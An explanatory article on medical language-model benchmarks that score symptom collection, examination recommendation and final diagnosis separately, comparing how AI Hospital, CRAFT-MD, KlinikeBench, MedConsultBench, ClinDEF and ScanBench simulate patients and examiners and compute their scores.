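# Evaluating language models on symptom collection, examination recommendation and final diagnosis as separate skills

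## What is tested when diagnosis is split into separate skills

Large language models answer medical exam questions well, sometimes better than physicians. Most medical benchmarks give the model a complete case and mark its answer right or wrong. Some newer ones simulate a whole consultation and score three skills separately: asking the patient about symptoms and history (symptom collection), choosing tests (examination recommendation) and naming the disease (final diagnosis).

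### One consultation, three skills

*AI Hospital* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from 506 Chinese medical records, includes a short example in which the doctor begins by only asking questions. The patient has a lump on the left side of the neck and, when swallowing, feels slight pain and something stuck in the throat. In answer to the doctor's questions, the patient says the lump is round, about 3 cm across, and has not noticeably grown or shrunk. The doctor then asks about fever, weight loss, palpitations, sweating and thyroid disease in the family, and the patient reports none of these.

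The doctor then orders an ultrasound and a CT scan of the neck. The ultrasound shows nodules on both sides of the thyroid, rated fairly low for suspicion on the scale radiologists use. The CT scan also shows the nodules but doesn't make clear what they are. The doctor therefore orders thyroid function tests and a fine needle aspiration biopsy, which draws cells out of the lump for inspection, and both come back normal. The doctor concludes that the nodules are probably benign and recommends a check every six to twelve months.

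Suppose an examiner turned this case into a written question. It would describe a round 3 cm lump, no fever, no weight loss, nodules on ultrasound and a normal biopsy, and ask for the diagnosis. The examiner would already have chosen which symptoms to ask about and which tests to order, so the question would test only the final diagnosis. A model that would never have thought of a biopsy can read the result and answer correctly. The choice of facts is also a hint, because a candidate who reads that there was no weight loss learns that weight loss matters here.

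Fan and colleagues tested GPT-4, a 2023 model that newer ones have since surpassed, on both versions. When it had to conduct the consultation, it scored 69 out of 100 for symptoms, 41 for examinations and 29 for diagnosis. When it received the patient's whole file instead, its diagnosis score rose to 59. It also scored 100 for symptoms and examinations in that version, but those scores don't measure skill because the file already contained the findings.

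### Terms and arithmetic

The model under test, called the doctor agent, talks to a simulated patient and gets medical test results from a program called the examiner. The patient is usually another language model working from a hidden case file. In the interactive condition, the doctor agent has to obtain the findings itself, while in the full-information condition it receives them all at once.

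The chief complaint is what the patient volunteers at the start. In AI Hospital, it contains 1.7 symptoms on average, out of 6.8 in the full case, so the doctor agent has to ask to learn about the other five or so. The differential diagnosis is the list of diseases that could still explain the findings, which a doctor tries to shorten during the consultation. The gold standard is the answer the benchmark uses to mark the model. It is less certain than its name suggests, since it is usually what one physician wrote in a record or what a few clinicians agreed on.

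Three measures recur in the scoring. Say that the gold standard for a case lists five tests, and the doctor agent orders four, of which three are on the list. Recall is the share of the reference items that the model found, here 3 out of 5, or 60%. Precision is the share of the model's own items that appear in the reference, here 3 out of 4, or 75%. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 67%

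A plain average would give almost the same figure here (67.5%), but F1 differs more when precision and recall are far apart. A doctor agent that orders twenty tests, including all five reference tests, has a recall of 100% and a precision of 25%. Its plain average is 62.5%, nearly as high as the careful doctor's, while its F1 is only 40%.

Fan and colleagues apply the same measures to diagnoses. In the interactive condition, GPT-4 named about 1.5 diseases per case. Half of these were in the medical record (50% precision), but they covered only 22% of the diseases the record listed (22% recall), for an F1 of 30%. Precision counts every item outside the reference as an error, including a sensible test that the original physician happened not to order. This weakness matters more for tests than for diseases.

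### The precedent in medical education

Medical schools have faced the same problem when testing students. In the traditional clinical examination, two examiners watched a student deal with a few patients. The result depended heavily on which patients the student was given, and a test of history taking could easily turn into a test of factual knowledge. In 1975, teachers in Scotland described an alternative, the Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE). Students rotate through a series of stations, which lasted five minutes each in the original version. At one they take a history from a person briefed to play a patient, at another they examine a heart or read an X-ray, and examiners at some stations fill in a checklist. Students answer questions about their findings at the next station, so they cannot read the questions and then go back to collect what they missed.

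The separate marks also revealed differences between students that a single overall mark would have hidden. Of seven students who fell short in one early sitting, three were weak throughout, two had trouble recognising and interpreting findings, one examined patients badly, and one seemed to be weak only on the heart and circulation.

Such a test is usually placed among other tests using the pyramid that the psychologist George Miller proposed in 1990. *Revisiting Miller's pyramid in medical education* (Witheridge, Ferns and Scott-Smith, 2019) matches the pyramid's four levels to test methods. Written exams and ordinary multiple-choice questions test whether a student "knows", essays and clinical problem-solving exercises test whether the student "knows how", simulated patients test whether the student "shows how", and only observation in a real clinic tests what the student "does". *MedQA-CS*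 (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies the pyramid to language models, placing multiple-choice benchmarks on the two lowest levels and its own OSCE-style benchmark at "shows how".

No benchmark with a simulated patient reaches a higher level than that. The pyramid makes the value of its top level look more certain than it is. *Work based assessment* (Norcini, 2003) calls it a "sensible but still unproved assumption" that watching doctors in practice reflects their routine performance much better than testing them does.

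### How doctors form and test hypotheses

The case for marking questions and tests separately rests on a view of how doctors diagnose. In the 1970s psychologists asked physicians and students to think aloud while interviewing simulated patients. *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making* (Elstein and Schwarz, 2002), a review of that work and later research, reports that doctors form a few hypotheses early and then check for the findings each one predicts. The questions in the neck-lump case fit this pattern, since palpitations and sweating would point to an overactive thyroid, and weight loss would raise the suspicion of cancer.

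The same review also treats diagnosis as the revision of a probability, which explains why some questions are more useful than others. Suppose a doctor puts the chance of a disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Finding a symptom that is four times as common in people with the disease as in people without it raises the odds to 4 to 4, or 50%. A symptom equally common in both groups leaves the chance at 20%, and so would ten more like it. A good interviewer therefore asks questions whose answers help separate the remaining possible diagnoses, and the number of questions is a poor guide to interviewing skill.

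Staged benchmarks depend on a distinction made by Elstein and Schwarz: "Accuracy and thoroughness are analytically separable." A doctor can collect all the relevant information and misinterpret it, or collect too little and interpret it correctly. A score for the diagnosis alone does not distinguish these two problems.

The same research also limits what a score for one stage can mean. Unsuccessful diagnosticians and students tested hypotheses just as successful diagnosticians did. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* reports that experts and novices differed in the quality of their hypotheses, and that a doctor's performance on one case did not predict performance on another. In familiar cases, experienced doctors often recognise the disease without testing hypotheses. Elstein and Schwarz conclude that problem-solving skill can be separated from knowledge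 of the subject in analysis but not in practice. A symptom-collection score therefore reflects both strategy and knowledge of the diseases in that set of cases, rather than a general talent for asking questions, and it means little unless it is based on many cases.

### What each score is meant to show

The symptom score is meant to show whether the doctor agent has useful hypotheses and follows them up. The examination score is meant to show whether it can identify which result would distinguish between the diseases it still considers possible. Fan and colleagues give the example of a patient whose gallstones GPT-4 missed because it never recommended an abdominal ultrasound, an omission that skill at interpreting results could not have made up for.

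In the interactive condition, the diagnosis score depends on all three skills, because a model can interpret only the information it has gathered. The score isolates interpretation only in the full-information condition, which is why many of these benchmarks run both conditions.

All three scores measure behaviour, from which reasoning can only be inferred. Witheridge and colleagues make this objection to the OSCE, arguing that a student can ask the right questions, or name the right disease, on faulty reasoning. They cite a study of 65 fourth-year students at a single school, whose OSCE scores did not correlate with their diagnostic reasoning scores. The study is small, but the objection applies equally to language models.

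Separate scores reveal omissions that a good diagnosis score hides. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models on 333 cases written by clinicians. Claude Opus 5 named the right disease in 90.7% of cases and raised 89.9% of the must-ask topics, which the clinicians had decided a doctor has to bring up. It completed all the required clinical actions, such as ordering tests, in only 44.1% of cases. The last figure looks worse than it is, because a case fails if a single action is missing. The median case requires five actions, and a model with an independent 85% chance of completing each one would complete all five about 44% of the time. Still, in more than half the cases Claude Opus 5 left out at least one action that the clinicians considered necessary.

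### From exam questions to simulated consultations, 2023-25

Until about 2023, the standard tests were multiple-choice sets such as MedQA, drawn from medical licensing exams. Simulated consultations then appeared in quick succession. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Automatic Evaluation for LLMs' Clinical Capabilities*, built one for urology that already measured information gathering, test recommendations and diagnosis separately. Yao and colleagues adapted 44 cases used to practise for the clinical skills part of the US licensing exam, and AI Hospital followed.

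The best-known demonstration of how conversation affects diagnostic accuracy is CRAFT-MD, which Johri, Jeong and colleagues introduced in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (*Nature Medicine*). They used 2,000 written case descriptions (vignettes), 1,800 of them from MedQA, and tested the models on each vignette twice, once by having them read it and once by having them question a simulated patient who knew it and answered in lay language. The figures below give the percentage of correct diagnoses with four answer choices and with none. They are historical, since the models date from around 2023.

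| Model | Vignette, four choices | Conversation, four choices | Vignette, no choices | Conversation, no choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.0 | 62.7 | 48.6 | 26.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.7 | 46.7 | 37.5 | 16.9 |
| Mistral-v2-7b | 63.7 | 42.6 | 22.2 | 6.6 |
| LLaMA-2-7b | 39.5 | 31.9 | 16.9 | 6.6 |

Every model did worse in conversation, with or without answer choices, possibly because facts scattered over many turns are harder to use than facts in a paragraph. Johri and colleagues tested this explanation by rewriting each finished conversation as a short summary and asking again. With four choices, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 62.7% to 66.9%, recovering only about 4 of the 19 points it had lost. Without choices, its accuracy hardly changed. Most of the loss seems to come from facts that were never mentioned in the conversation.

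Part of the drop in accuracy came from the test's design. CRAFT-MD had no examiner and instructed the doctor agent to ask about symptoms, medical history, medications and family history, whereas exam vignettes often also contain physical findings and laboratory values. Its results therefore cannot be used to determine how much of the drop came from poor questions and how much from missing tests. That requires a benchmark that scores each stage separately.

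### The same comparison with newer models

The gap persists in newer models than those in that table. *Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,000 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated encounters in which asking, testing and diagnosing are separate actions. All seven models scored between 24.8 and 36.5 percentage points lower than they did with full information. GPT-6 Luna fell from 83.9% to 47.4%, under a marking rule that also accepts the right category of disease. The larger reasoning models were not tested, so these results are little evidence of how the best available systems would perform.

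Ravenda and colleagues then tested diagnosis separately from information gathering. They took the transcripts of the best interviewer, GLM 5.3 Flash, removed its diagnosis, and had every other model diagnose from them. Llama 4 Scout's score rose from 23.6% to 48.0%. GPT-6 Luna reached 56.3%, slightly above GLM's own 54.4%, though the difference is within chance. Much of the weaker models' difficulty was therefore in interviewing. Yet every model stayed well below its full-information score, so even the best interviewer had missed useful evidence. The complete case also includes investigations that can reveal the diagnosis by themselves, which makes the full-information score a generous upper limit.

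Three other comparisons also found a loss. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) reports a loss of 13 to 39 points, and *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports about 13%. *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2026) reports about 20% on average, with a substantial drop for GPT-5 too.

The exception is in KlinikeBench, where GPT-5.4 diagnosed 12.9 points more accurately in conversation than from a single written summary, and two smaller OpenAI models also improved. This is probably because the models could order tests in conversation, while the summary contained what a clinic learns at intake (complaint, duration, history, medications, allergies) but apparently no test results. The size of the gap therefore depends on what the written version contains, and a model that does worse in conversation than with a complete record may still do better than with an intake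 summary. Even compared with the intake summary, some models did worse in conversation. DeepSeek-v4-pro fell from 63.9% to 29.4%, although it could ask the patient for everything in the summary.

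## Turning a patient case into a simulated consultation

To turn the record of a past consultation into a simulated one with a language model as the doctor, benchmark builders must decide which facts to give the simulated patient, which to give the examiner, and how each should answer when the doctor agent asks about something the record doesn't mention. These decisions affect the scores because the doctor agent can reason only from the answers it gets.

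### How AI Hospital divides a record

Fan and colleagues collected cases from iiyi.com, a Chinese website of clinical cases, and had 506 after dropping the incomplete ones. Surgery (180 cases), internal medicine (153) and obstetrics and gynaecology (94) make up most of the set. Each record contains at least one examination, and 3.5 on average, so the set leaves out colds and other illnesses that a doctor would recognise from symptoms alone.

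They then split each record into three parts. The simulated patient gets the subjective part, which is what a patient could tell a doctor, such as symptoms, past illnesses and habits. The examiner gets the objective part, which covers the physical examination, laboratory tests and imaging. Neither gets the third part, which contains the physician's diagnosis, reasons and treatment, because it is used for marking. Because of this split, the doctor agent has to request findings that a real doctor would notice without ordering a test, such as a tender abdomen.

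The consultation then runs as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes the patient's opening complaint from the record.
2. The doctor agent asks questions. GPT-3.5 plays the patient and answers briefly, in everyday language, from the subjective part of the record. Its instructions ask for truthful answers, but it need not volunteer anything after the opening complaint.
3. When the doctor agent recommends a test, the patient passes the request to the examiner, which is also GPT-3.5.
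4. The examiner first picks out the names of the tests in the request and refuses if there are none. This stops a doctor agent from fishing for results. Fan and colleagues tried 50 vague requests, such as one for the latest examination details, and the examiner refused them all. If the request does name a test, the examiner looks up the result and reports it.
5. The conversation ends when the doctor agent gives its diagnosis, or after 10 turns.
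6. The doctor agent writes a report in five parts: symptoms, examinations, diagnosis, reasons for the diagnosis, and treatment plan. The marking compares this report with the record, so a symptom that came up in conversation but is missing from the report may not count.

Ten turns can cover a case with about five hidden symptoms and three or four tests, because the doctor agent can ask several questions or request several tests in one turn. The neck-lump consultation takes only six doctor turns, including the diagnosis. GPT-4 didn't usually run out of turns either. Medical students checked 50 of its consultations, which contained 378 exchanges with the patient and 61 with the examiner, or about 7.6 and 1.2 per case. GPT-4 typically went to the examiner once before giving its diagnosis, though some of those 61 requests may have named several tests.

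A weakness of this method is that the record contains only what the original physician asked about and wrote down. If the doctor agent asks about recent travel and the record doesn't mention it, the patient's instructions have no rule for how to answer, so GPT-3.5 has to guess. The instructions do have a rule for tests, but it causes a different problem.

### Tests that the original physician never ordered

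The examiner is instructed to answer "No abnormalities" when a requested test is not among the results. This is often harmless, because physicians tend to skip tests they have no reason to order, and most of those would have come back normal. The rule goes wrong when the doctor agent requests a sensible test but the original physician chose a different one for the same purpose.

In an invented case, a young man has pain in the lower right of his abdomen. His physician ordered an ultrasound, saw an inflamed appendix and sent him to surgery without a CT scan. The doctor agent puts the chance of appendicitis at 50% and orders a CT scan, which is also reasonable. The examiner finds no CT scan in the record and reports no abnormalities.

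Suppose a CT scan looks normal in 5 of 100 patients with appendicitis and in 95 of 100 patients without it. A normal scan is then 19 times as common in people without the disease, so it lowers a 50% chance of appendicitis to 5%. If the examiner falsely reports a normal scan, a doctor agent that reasons well will drop the correct diagnosis. It will lose marks for the diagnosis, and it may also lose marks for examinations because the CT scan isn't in the record. A doctor agent that ignored the scan and kept its first guess would score higher.

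The normal biopsy in the neck-lump example raises the same doubt. The example doesn't show whether the original physician took a biopsy, and if not, the examiner's rule would have produced much the same reply. The medical students' check of the examiner can't settle such cases, because they compared its statements with the record, and the record doesn't show what an unperformed test would have found.

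There are at least three other ways to fill the gap. The table applies each rule to the CT scan in the invented case.

| Rule for a test that is not in the record | Reply to the CT order | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Report it as normal | No abnormalities | A false result points away from the right diagnosis |
| Report recorded results only | Not available | The reply reveals that the original physician managed without a CT scan |
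| Let a language model that knows the case invent a result | Inflamed appendix | Invented results fit the disease better than real ones do |
| Let a model trained on records predict a result | Probably an inflamed appendix, sometimes a normal one | The prediction may be wrong for this patient |

Reporting only the recorded results never puts a false fact into the consultation, but it reveals which tests the physician ordered. Because physicians mostly order tests that bear on the diagnosis, a doctor agent could learn a good deal by ordering many tests and noting which ones have results.

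KlinikeBench follows this rule only in part. Fang and colleagues explain in their appendix that a missing laboratory result may be reported as not available, but a more general request for results can return one labelled as a mock result. Missing vital signs take fixed default values, as do some empty fields for history, medication and allergies. The default vital signs can repeat AI Hospital's problem. If a patient's story includes a fever but the case contains no temperature reading, the doctor agent gets the default temperature.

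Inventing results solves the appendicitis problem, because the doctor agent now gets an informative result from any sensible test it orders. In SDBench, which researchers at Microsoft published in 2025, a language model called the gatekeeper has access to a complete published case. It releases a finding only when the doctor agent asks for it, and makes up a plausible result if the case contains none. The simulated hospital in *CP-Env* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also generates results for the laboratory and imaging tests that a specialist orders.

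*ClinDEF* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives its examiner a description of the patient's disease and the doctor agent's request, and tells it to write a medically plausible report from its own knowledge. The examiner must not name the disease, and must answer "normal" for any test unrelated to it. For numerical tests, it may say only normal, elevated or reduced.

Leaving out the numbers prevents contradictory figures, but it also means the doctor agent doesn't have to interpret whether a value is worryingly high. A more general problem is that the examiner starts from the diagnosis. In the invented case above, a real CT scan would miss 5 of 100 cases of appendicitis, but a language model given this diagnosis will rarely write a false negative. Simulated tests are therefore more reliable than hospital tests, and a doctor agent won't be penalised for trusting every result too much.

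DiagGym, also from 2025, tries to avoid this problem by training a model on electronic health records to predict a test's result from the patient's history. In principle, such a model can reproduce the false negatives and borderline values found in real patients. But its predictions are still guesses about the individual patient. They should be weakest for tests that physicians seldom order for that kind of patient, because the training records contain few examples, and these are often the tests a benchmark needs the model for.

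### Cases that clinicians write

Many of AI Hospital's problems come from using records that physicians wrote for other purposes. In KlinikeBench, 35 clinicians from Canada and China wrote the cases for the test. They started with a disease, chose findings from databases that link diseases to their typical signs, and added details. They also drew on published case reports.

The clinicians also wrote down what the patient does not have. This closes one of the gaps in AI Hospital, because a simulated patient with "no fever" in its file doesn't have to guess. They then specified the patient's background and way of speaking, the must-ask topics, the required actions and any alternative diagnoses that count as correct. A language model helped with wording and formatting. Before approving a case, the clinicians ran it as a live simulation, marked individual replies as correct, partial or wrong,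 and revised whatever didn't work. The resulting 333 tasks cover 304 different diagnoses, 278 of which occur only once.

The doctor agent acts through tools, which are commands for tasks such as ordering a laboratory test, reading vital signs, prescribing a drug or referring the patient. The benchmark has 140 tools, and each case offers between 3 and 24. Because every command is recorded, a program can determine exactly what the doctor agent did.

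The list of tools also makes the task less open-ended than in AI Hospital, where the doctor agent has to think of each test unprompted. The average KlinikeBench case offers 10.7 tools and requires 5.8 of them, so a doctor agent that used every tool on the list would do well on this part if it had enough turns.

KlinikeBench's 140 tools also provide few test results. Of these, 101 are diagnostic studies, such as electromyography (a recording of the electrical activity of muscles), which return a finding stored for the case. The benchmark has only 132 such findings, about two for every five cases, and a language model wrote them in advance. Most other tools look up the case's starting data or just log the action. Ordering a laboratory test, for example, produces an acknowledgement but no new measurement. KlinikeBench is therefore good at measuring whether a doctor agent takes the actions that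 clinicians expect, but much weaker at measuring whether it can use a test result to revise its conclusions.

The main advantage over AI Hospital is control, because a clinician has thought about each case as a test, knows what the doctor agent should do and has seen how the simulated patient behaves. The cases are less realistic, since one that starts from a diagnosis and its typical signs is likely to lack the irrelevant complaints and partly explained findings of a real record. Clinicians' time also limits the number of cases.

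### A patient that follows fixed rules

In both AI Hospital and KlinikeBench, a language model decides what the patient reveals. *MedConsultBench*, by Qiao, Huang and colleagues at the Chinese online services company Meituan (2026), replaces that decision with a lookup. It starts from 35,792 real online consultations in 17 medical departments and represents each case as a list of minimal facts, such as "fever for 3 days" or "no chest pain". It also groups the questions doctors asked in those consultations into 100 templates, such as when a symptom began, how severe it is, or which medicines the patient takes.

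When the doctor agent asks a question, the program finds the closest template, looks up the facts in the case that belong to that template, and inserts them into a ready-made reply. If no template fits, the program gives a standard evasive answer. The doctor agent asks one question per turn, for up to 20 turns.

This patient is the most repeatable of those discussed here, since the same question always releases the same facts. It can't invent a symptom, and it can't reveal the diagnosis unless one of its facts does. The program also records which facts it released at each turn, which helps in scoring the order and efficiency of the questions.

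The drawback is that the simulated patient can handle only the kinds of questions that doctors asked in those consultations. Suppose a doctor agent suspects heart failure and asks whether the patient sleeps propped up on pillows, which is a good question because people with heart failure often get breathless lying flat. The program might match it to a template about breathing, to one about sleep, or to none. The doctor agent could then get an unhelpful answer even though its question was better than the usual one, and the reply would not show that the matching had failed.

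A broad question, by contrast, can reveal everything filed under its template. How much this matters depends on how specific the templates are. Qiao and colleagues describe 100 templates, but their printed instructions for classifying doctors' questions list only 18 categories, one of which is "associated symptoms". If the categories are that coarse, a single general question could reveal much of the case.

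MedConsultBench also has no examiner. After the questions, the doctor agent moves straight on to the diagnosis, then to a treatment plan and the patient's follow-up questions. Qiao and colleagues justify this by pointing out that people who consult a doctor online often haven't had any tests. Leaving out the examiner fits that setting and avoids the problem of unrecorded tests, but it also prevents the benchmark from measuring examination recommendation. They also acknowledge that their simulated patient is too orderly, since real patients can be frightened or confused, or give an unreliable account of their illness.

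### Cases generated from a knowledge graph

AI Hospital's records come from a public website, and Fang and colleagues have released all 333 KlinikeBench tasks. Future models may therefore be trained on these cases and memorize the answers. Tang and colleagues avoid this by generating new cases for each evaluation.

The program draws a disease from a knowledge graph, a database that links diseases to symptoms, and fetches a passage about the disease from a medical encyclopedia. A language model then uses this material to write a patient file, including the patient's circumstances, medical history, symptoms, physical findings and test results. In the published example, a 35-year-old woman bled severely after giving birth and could not breastfeed, and she now has fatigue, weight gain, headaches and no periods. A textbook would list all of these for a failing pituitary gland, which sits below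 the brain and controls several hormones.

In ClinDEF, GPT-5 plays both the patient and the examiner. In each turn the doctor agent may ask one question, request one physical examination or order one test, and it must commit to a single disease within 15 turns. Tang and colleagues describe the patient and examiner as strictly bound to the case file, but the patient is instructed to improvise when its information doesn't cover a question, and the examiner to draw on its own medical knowledge. Unlike AI Hospital's patient, which has only the subjective part of a record, ClinDEF's patient also receives a description of its own disease. This keeps its answers consistent with the disease but gives it knowledge that a real patient would not have.

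A generator can produce any number of cases for any disease in the graph without using private records, but it can't easily produce an atypical patient. The graph and the encyclopedia both describe how a disease usually presents, so the cases are likely to favour a model that has memorised such descriptions, even if it has never seen these particular patients. Tang and colleagues say that real cases remain the gold standard. A generated case also has no original physician whose test orders can be compared with the doctor agent's, so the benchmark needs another way to evaluate the agent's choice of tests.

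Generating new cases also makes results harder to repeat exactly, because a later evaluation uses different patients. Tang and colleagues deal with this by running every model on five sets of 300 cases and reporting the average. The standard error of diagnostic accuracy, which estimates how far the average might be off by chance, is between 1 and 3 percentage points, so a difference of a point or two between models is weak evidence that one is better.

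### Turn limits and repeated runs

The limits of 10, 15, 20 and 32 turns in these four benchmarks are not directly comparable because they count turns differently. AI Hospital allows several questions per turn, while ClinDEF and MedConsultBench allow only one. KlinikeBench counts tool calls toward its 32 turns and separately limits the conversation with the patient to 10 turns. ClinDEF's limit seems to matter little, since the models it tested averaged between 3.9 and 8.3 turns.

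KlinikeBench's step limit can affect a model's results. Fang and colleagues reran 50 cases with higher limits and counted how often each of five models met every requirement of a case. Grok-4.7 did so in 22% of cases with the default limit, 50% with 45 steps, 38% with 60 and 30% with no limit. Chance could explain the changes in the other four models' results. Removing the limit should presumably help Grok-4.7 at least as much as raising it to 45, so part of its gain is probably luck. Even so, some of what looks like poor clinical judgement under the default limit may be a failure to budget turns.

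Results from 50 cases depend heavily on chance. KlinikeBench's simulated patient runs at a setting that makes its replies vary from one run to the next, and the models' own choices vary too. In two of Fang and colleagues' 50-case experiments, apparently with the same patient, judge and limit, Claude Opus 5 met every requirement in 34% of cases in one and 24% in the other, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 20% and 8%. The main results use all 333 cases and should be steadier, but each model went through each case only once.

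## Scoring symptom collection

After the consultation, a benchmark has a transcript and sometimes a report written by the doctor agent. Scoring symptom collection requires a list of what the agent should have asked or found out, and a rule for comparing the transcript or report with that list. AI Hospital, KlinikeBench, MedConsultBench and ScanBench differ on both. *Baichuan-M3* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes ScanBench, which the Chinese company Baichuan built to test its own medical model.

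### An invented consultation

A 29-year-old woman tells the doctor agent that she has had bad headaches for a month and that they make her feel sick. The agent asks five questions, one per turn, and learns that each attack lasts about a day, that the pain is throbbing and on one side of her head, that light hurts her eyes, that her mother has migraines, and that she works in an office. It then correctly diagnoses migraine.

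The doctor agent never asks whether the headache came on suddenly, which can be a sign of bleeding around the brain. It also doesn't ask about weakness or numbness, or about fever and a stiff neck, which can point to meningitis. Doctors call such warning signs red flags. The patient has none of them, but the agent hasn't ruled them out.

The table gives an invented reference for each benchmark. Dou and colleagues label ScanBench's items as critical or supplementary but don't give numerical weights, so the weights of 2 and 1 are an assumption.

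| Fact | How the doctor agent learned it | In AI Hospital's record | KlinikeBench must-ask topic | ScanBench weight | MedConsultBench minimum set and weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nausea | Volunteered | Yes | Yes | 2 | In the set, 2 |
| Attacks last a day | Asked | Yes | Yes | 2 | In the set, 2 |
| Pain on one side | Asked | Yes | No | 1 | In the set, 2 |
| Throbbing pain | Asked | Yes | No | 1 | In the set, 2 |
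| Light hurts her eyes | Asked | Yes | Yes | 2 | In the set, 2 |
| Mother has migraines | Asked | No | No | 1 | Outside, 2 |
| Office job | Asked | No | No | 1 | Outside, 1 |
| No sudden onset | Not learned | No | Yes | 2 | In the set, 3 |
| No weakness or numbness | Not learned | Yes | No | 2 | In the set, 3 |
| No fever or stiff neck | Not learned | Yes | No | 2 | In the set, 3 |

### Grading the written report

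In AI Hospital, GPT-4 compares the symptom section of the doctor agent's report with the record and picks one of four grades, from "mostly unmastered" (1) to "comprehensive mastery" (4).

Fan and colleagues don't print the formula that turns these grades into scores out of 100, but their results show what it must be. Dividing the grade by 4 would make 25 the lowest possible score, and some models scored well below 25 on other sections of the report, which use the same scale. The formula that fits is

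score = (grade − 1) / 3 × 100

which turns the four grades into 0, 33.3, 66.7 and 100. It also predicts that, in a sample of 50 reports, moving one report up by one grade raises the average by 0.67 points. Fan and colleagues give scores for such a sample, and all of them are multiples of 0.67.

In the invented consultation, the report would contain five of the seven facts in the record. GPT-4 would probably call that "substantial mastery", for a score of 66.7. But it must also judge how important each point is, and it might decide that leaving out fever and weakness makes the report only "partial", for a score of 33.3. Such jumps matter less when scores are averaged over 506 cases. Fan and colleagues estimate that the averages vary by chance by between 1.3 and 2.8 points for single models.

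This method gives full credit for the nausea, which the patient mentioned without being asked. It doesn't penalise the model for not asking about sudden onset, because the original physician didn't record an answer either. Useless questions don't lower the score, but they use up turns.

The single models scored between 52.6 (Baichuan-13B) and 69.0 (GPT-4). The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. GPT-4's average corresponds to a grade of 3.07, almost exactly "substantial mastery". When GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the Chinese model Wenxin-4 interviewed the same patient separately and a moderator combined their findings, the score rose to 80.3. Part of the gain may come from the moderator, which could question the patient again about disputed points, but the models probably also missed different information.

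### Counting the must-ask topics

KlinikeBench scores the doctor agent's questions against a list of must-ask topics for each case. The median case has four topics and the longest list has 26. GPT-5.4-mini uses the transcript to judge whether the doctor agent explicitly raised each topic. Must-ask coverage is the share of topics raised, averaged over all cases.

Facts the patient volunteers don't count toward coverage. In the invented consultation, the doctor agent raised the length of the attacks and the sensitivity to light, but not nausea or sudden onset. Its coverage is 2 out of 4, or 50%. If volunteered facts counted, it would be 75%.

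The rule is reasonable because a talkative simulated patient could otherwise raise the score of a doctor agent that asked almost nothing. But it can also reward a doctor agent for asking about something the patient has just said. A good doctor might respond to the nausea by asking whether she vomits, and the judge would probably accept that. A doctor who notes the nausea and moves on loses a quarter of the marks for the case.

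Of the 31 models that Fang and colleagues tested, GPT-5.6-sol had the highest coverage, at 90.8%. Nineteen models scored between 80% and 91%, and newer models were not consistently better. GPT-4.1 scored 89.1%, while the much more recent Claude Opus 5.5 scored 84.4%. With so many scores this high, coverage no longer separates strong models well, although it does identify weak interviewers such as GLM-5.1, which scored 30.8%.

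### A long checklist with two weights

ScanBench's checklists are much longer, with 20 to 35 items per case and an average of about 29. It has 8,857 items across 303 cases from 12 departments, and more than a third of the cases come from general practice. Of the items, 55.8% concern the present illness. The rest cover past illnesses, personal and social history, family history and, where relevant, obstetric and gynaecological history.

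Dou and colleagues give each checklist item one of two weights, critical or supplementary. The critical items, 51.3% of the total, matter for the diagnosis or for ruling out a danger. GPT-4.1 checks which items the doctor agent covered. The checklist leaves out points that a model could collect by asking the same questions in every consultation, such as the patient's age and sex.

The table's checklist is only a third of the usual length, but the arithmetic is the same. The doctor agent covered three critical and four supplementary items, if the volunteered nausea counts. That is 7 out of 10 items, or 70%. With the weights it is

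(3 × 2 + 4 × 1) / (6 × 2 + 4 × 1) = 10/16 = 62.5%

The weighted score is lower because everything the doctor agent missed was critical.

Baichuan-M3 scored 74.9 on this part of the benchmark, 12.4 points more than the runner-up, GPT-5.2-High. Dou and colleagues divide the inquiry score into four components. Baichuan-M3 scored 84.5 for establishing the details of symptoms, 75.8 for recognising danger signs, 72.6 for asking about related symptoms that the patient hadn't mentioned, and 59.9 for following a standard structure. GPT-5.2-High scored 54.5 for related symptoms. Its score for danger signs stayed around 50 even in longer conversations, so more turns alone would not have closed the gap.

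Baichuan made both the benchmark and the winning model, Baichuan-M3, which it trained with rewards based on similar checklists of clinical points. Other companies' models had no such preparation. The result shows that this training works on this kind of test, but it is weaker evidence that Baichuan-M3 would interview patients better under someone else's scoring rules.

### A minimum set of facts

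MedConsultBench scores the doctor agent on the facts it obtained. For each diagnosis, Qiao and colleagues compiled a "Minimal Necessary Information" set of at most 12 facts that doctors typically use to support the diagnosis or rule it out. They collected candidate facts from past consultations and clinical guidelines, and clinicians then shortened the list. If a case has several diagnoses, its set combines the sets for all of them.

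Clinicians didn't always agree on which facts were essential. Their agreement was 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. A typical dispute was whether a history of smoking is essential for diagnosing pneumonia. Qiao and colleagues settled such cases by calling a fact essential whenever a guideline explicitly lists it, so their "minimum" set is somewhat larger than a strict minimum.

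**Completeness.** The printed formula multiplies the share of the minimum set that the doctor agent found by a bonus for speed:

completeness = (facts found in the set / facts in the set) × (20 / turn of diagnosis)

In the invented consultation, the doctor agent obtained four of the eight facts by asking. The nausea doesn't count because the formula counts only facts revealed during the turns. If we count the fifth question as the turn of diagnosis, completeness is 4/8 × 20/5 = 2.0, where 20 is the turn limit.

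That result contradicts Qiao and colleagues' description of the score, in which a doctor agent gets 1.0 for finding the whole set in the first turn and less for finding it later. Under their formula, finding the whole set in the first turn gives 20, and taking until the last permitted turn gives 1.0. The appendix repeats the formula, and the real consultations used as a baseline score 1.785, which would be impossible if 1.0 were the maximum. The scores therefore seem to come from the formula, and the description seems to be wrong.

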